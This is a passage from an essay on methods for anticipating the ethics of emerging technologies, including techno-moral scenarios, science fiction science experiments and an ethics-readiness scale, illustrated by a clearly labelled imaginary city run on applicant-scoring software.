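The participants thought the novel showed an intensified version of the present. In their own versions, people and institutions account for what they do, but privacy remains. Krishna considers the method useful for early reflection but less suitable for recommending policies or judging a particular product.

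Ideally, the people most affected by the technology would write these futures. These six volunteered, probably because the subject already interested them, and four had backgrounds in education. The organisers also chose a dystopia because they expected a cheerful story to produce less criticism, so the criticism they received is unsurprising. A workshop on applicant scores could instead recruit people the software had rejected and some recruiters who use it. They would know things a designer would have to invent, such as what people leave out of an application when they suspect a machine will read it.

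### Letting morals change too

All these methods draw out people's current values, but a technology can change those values before it becomes common. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, give the example of the contraceptive pill, which changed people's attitudes to premarital sex as well as their behaviour. Someone judging the pill in advance by the standards of 1950 would have missed much of its effect.

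Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding devised techno-moral scenarios to deal with this. A project outline from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, lists three faults in ordinary scenarios: they treat moral questions haphazardly, leave out disputes, and assume that technology has no effect on moral beliefs. In a typical scenario about sustainability, some households are careful and others wasteful, and neither group's views change.

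To write a techno-moral scenario, the author starts with a moral habit that people take for granted and asks how a new technology would disturb it. The author then works out the resulting argument, with replies and counter-replies, and chooses a plausible ending. The result is a short story in which a new habit has replaced the old one. *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (Boenink, 2011) gives an example about medical nanotechnology and the rules for experiments on humans. *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink, 2009) uses the case of a pill for obesity, more than a decade before weight-loss drugs were widely discussed.

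In the scoring city, the old habit might be expecting a person to read your application. Applicants protest when software takes over. The vendor replies that human recruiters were prejudiced, and critics answer that the software learned from those recruiters' decisions. Suppose the dispute ends with a right to see one's file, much as arguments about credit scores did in some countries. Twenty years later, the rejected woman's daughter applies for a flat, and the landlord asks to meet her. She is offended because she thinks only a bigot would want to see a tenant first. Readers who share her mother's view have to consider whether the daughter's reaction reflects a loss or a better understanding.

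Authors are supposed to restrain their speculation by drawing on past disputes. Arnaldi's *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios* (2018) quotes advice to start from the side effects of earlier technologies, from arguments that recur whenever a new one appears, and from the different speeds at which parts of society change. This rules out some wild stories, but the author can still choose which precedent to follow. For example, if the author followed the precedent of lead in petrol, governments would eventually ban the score and the daughter would never have one.

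In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann criticises these scenarios by name, applying his older objection to judging changed people by today's values. A partial reply in Arnaldi's account is that the scenarios describe moral change without evaluating it. But the organisers then ask an audience whether such a future is desirable, and the audience can only answer with its present values.

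Nordmann would rather present the imagined world as a proposal, like a foreign country in a traveller's tale, and ask whether people like us would want to live that way. That works for criticism, but it doesn't help a government that needs to know what is coming. Nordmann thinks looking ahead can also make governments worse at predicting it. He cites fracking, an old idea that caught policymakers unprepared while they waited for the latest science to determine where energy would come from.

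### Trying the future out on people

People are often poor at predicting how they would behave, so Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon propose observing their behavior instead, using a method they call science fiction science. Researchers simulate a technology that does not yet exist, randomly assign people to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. The simulation can be a paragraph of text, a mock-up of an app or a scene in virtual reality. In one experiment, a hidden human controlled a robot that gave people orders. Many obeyed even when the orders made them uncomfortable, according to Nautilus' *How Science Fiction Can Save Us*.

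The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that the three researchers helped to create before the method had a name. It showed visitors a driverless car that was about to kill somebody and asked whom the car should spare. The pictures varied several factors at once, such as the number of people and their ages, so that the researchers could estimate how much each factor affected visitors' choices. Visitors made more than 40 million decisions. They generally preferred to save more lives and to save the young, but the strength of these preferences differed between cultures.

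With 40 million decisions, chance causes little error. If the decisions were independent, the standard error of a percentage would be at most 1 / (2 × √40,000,000), or about 0.008 percentage points. But the percentages measure what visitors to a website say about illustrated accidents. A study of how driverless taxis behave around fire engines may be more useful to a city that licenses them.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, came closer to measuring conduct. Two of the three researchers took part. The team trained a program to detect lies better than people can, and then varied whether participants, who had money at stake, could use it. Without the program, people were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. When it was available, only a minority asked for its verdict, but those who did relied on it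 consistently when making accusations. A survey about attitudes to lie detectors would probably not have revealed that pattern.

Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge three threats to such experiments. Participants may react differently from the technology's eventual users, society may change in the meantime, and the researchers may simulate the wrong technology. Nanotechnology is an example of the third threat. About twenty years ago, people answered surveys on how they felt about using it to improve their minds, but it then developed in other directions.

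Naked Capitalism's *Science Fiction Science and Artificial Intelligence in Our Future* (2025) considers this last threat the biggest problem, because researchers generally don't know in advance which questions to ask. Its writer worked next to a leading laboratory for genetically modified crops in the 1980s. The scientists there never expected the public to object, and they couldn't imagine any kind of farming but industrial farming. If they had run an experiment, they might have tested whether shoppers would pay less for modified maize without thinking to ask whether people wanted industrial farming.

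Rahwan and colleagues recommend choosing technologies that already exist as small prototypes and have moderate, fairly immediate effects, because a simulation of these is more likely to resemble the real thing. This excludes most of what *AI 2027* warns about, since researchers can't have volunteers interact with a superintelligence. For AI, Rahwan and colleagues suggest studying narrower uses, such as a system that decides which patients to treat first.

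Applicant scores would suit the method well. Researchers could ask 600 people to act as landlords and give 200 of them no score, 200 a score alone and 200 a score with reasons. They could then count how often each group accepts an applicant with a low score and good references. The experiment would show whether reasons make people more willing to overrule the software, but not whether one company will supply every landlord in a city, since that depends on years of competition.

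### Matching the question to the machine

A technology's maturity affects which of these methods is worth using. De Jong proposes a scale of "ethics readiness" that follows a nine-level scale of technical readiness, originally from NASA. At levels 1 to 3, researchers are still finding out whether the idea works, and predictions of its effects are mostly guesses. At this stage, ethicists should study what people hope and fear from it, who is making promises about it, and what those people assume. At levels 4 to 6, prototypes exist, and ethicists can begin to examine likely uses. At levels 7 to 9, the technology is on the market or close to it, and ethicists should concentrate on its consequences.

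De Jong places quantum computers at levels 1 to 3 on this scale and finds that people argue mainly about their effects, which makes most of the debate premature. Quantum sensors are further along, so more detailed questions about them are reasonable. The scale is a starting point, and De Jong accepts that an unlikely effect may still deserve attention if it would be large enough. That is a big exception for AI, because people who fear catastrophe would always invoke it.

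The scale also measures whether a device works, not how widely people use it. Scoring software is on sale, so it belongs at level 9, and ethicists should be asking what it does to applicants today. A city in which one score governs everything would need only more customers for this software and no further invention, and the scale has no level for wider adoption.

### The scoring city, sentence by sentence

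A writer can also check a finished story by marking each sentence as an observed fact, an extended trend, a free assumption or a value judgement. The table does this for the applicant-scoring dystopia, which extends the use of one score from a supermarket to a whole city.

| Sentence | Kind | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Landlords and employers buy scores on applicants. | Observed fact | Sales records showing that few of them do |
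| 2. Applicants seldom learn the reasons for a score. | Observed fact | A trial in which applicants ask for reasons and usually get them |
| 3. A supermarket's software gave a woman 48 because she had nursed her father for two years. | Free assumption | A documented case, which would make it a fact |
| 4. Each new customer makes the score more accurate, which attracts more customers. | Extended trend | Accuracy that stops improving as the vendor grows |
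| 5. By 2045 one company's score decides every job, tenancy and medical appointment in the city. | Extended trend | Yearly figures in which the largest vendor's share stalls |
| 6. No rival profits by hiring people whom the score undervalues. | Free assumption | One successful firm that does |
| 7. Lawmakers leave the practice alone. | Free assumption | A law that somebody enforces |
| 8. Landlords and clerks never overrule the number. | Free assumption | An experiment like the one with 600 landlords |
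| 9. It is wrong to refuse somebody for nursing a parent, and wrong to hide the reason. | Value judgement | A better moral argument, perhaps helped by facts about what explanations cost |

Sentence 1 is easy to support. In 2024, for example, the American tenant-screening company SafeRent settled a lawsuit by renters who said that its scores discriminated against them. One lawsuit can't support sentence 2, which needs a count because "seldom" is a claim about frequency.

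Sentence 3 is the most likely to mislead. The woman in it is imaginary, like the city, but the sentence reads more like a fact than anything else in the table because it is set in the present and includes a number, a specific kind of employer and a sick father.

Sentence 7 is already partly false in Europe. Rahwan and colleagues describe a European ban on social scoring as under consideration, but the EU's AI Act has prohibited some kinds of social scoring since February 2025. These include certain scores that lead to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A hiring score that makes a woman lose her flat sounds close to that, although a court would have to decide. A writer could move the city to another continent or explain why nobody enforces the law, and the second choice might make a better story.

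Sentence 5 would become a forecast if the writer added a probability. An earlier date, such as the end of 2030, would let people grade it within a few years, as the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions. A serious forecaster would start from the largest vendor's current share.

Measurement alone could not settle sentence 9. Suppose a study found that people with long gaps in their employment do leave new jobs sooner. Some readers would excuse the supermarket, while others would say that a society that needs people to nurse their parents should not let employers punish them for it. The daughter in the techno-moral version might disagree with both, so the writer should make clear that people living now are making the judgement.

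This kind of audit covers only what the author wrote down. The author never mentions the people who enter the data or answer the vendor's phone, some of whom might well score below 60, so the table has no row for Ward's question about who keeps an imagined world running.
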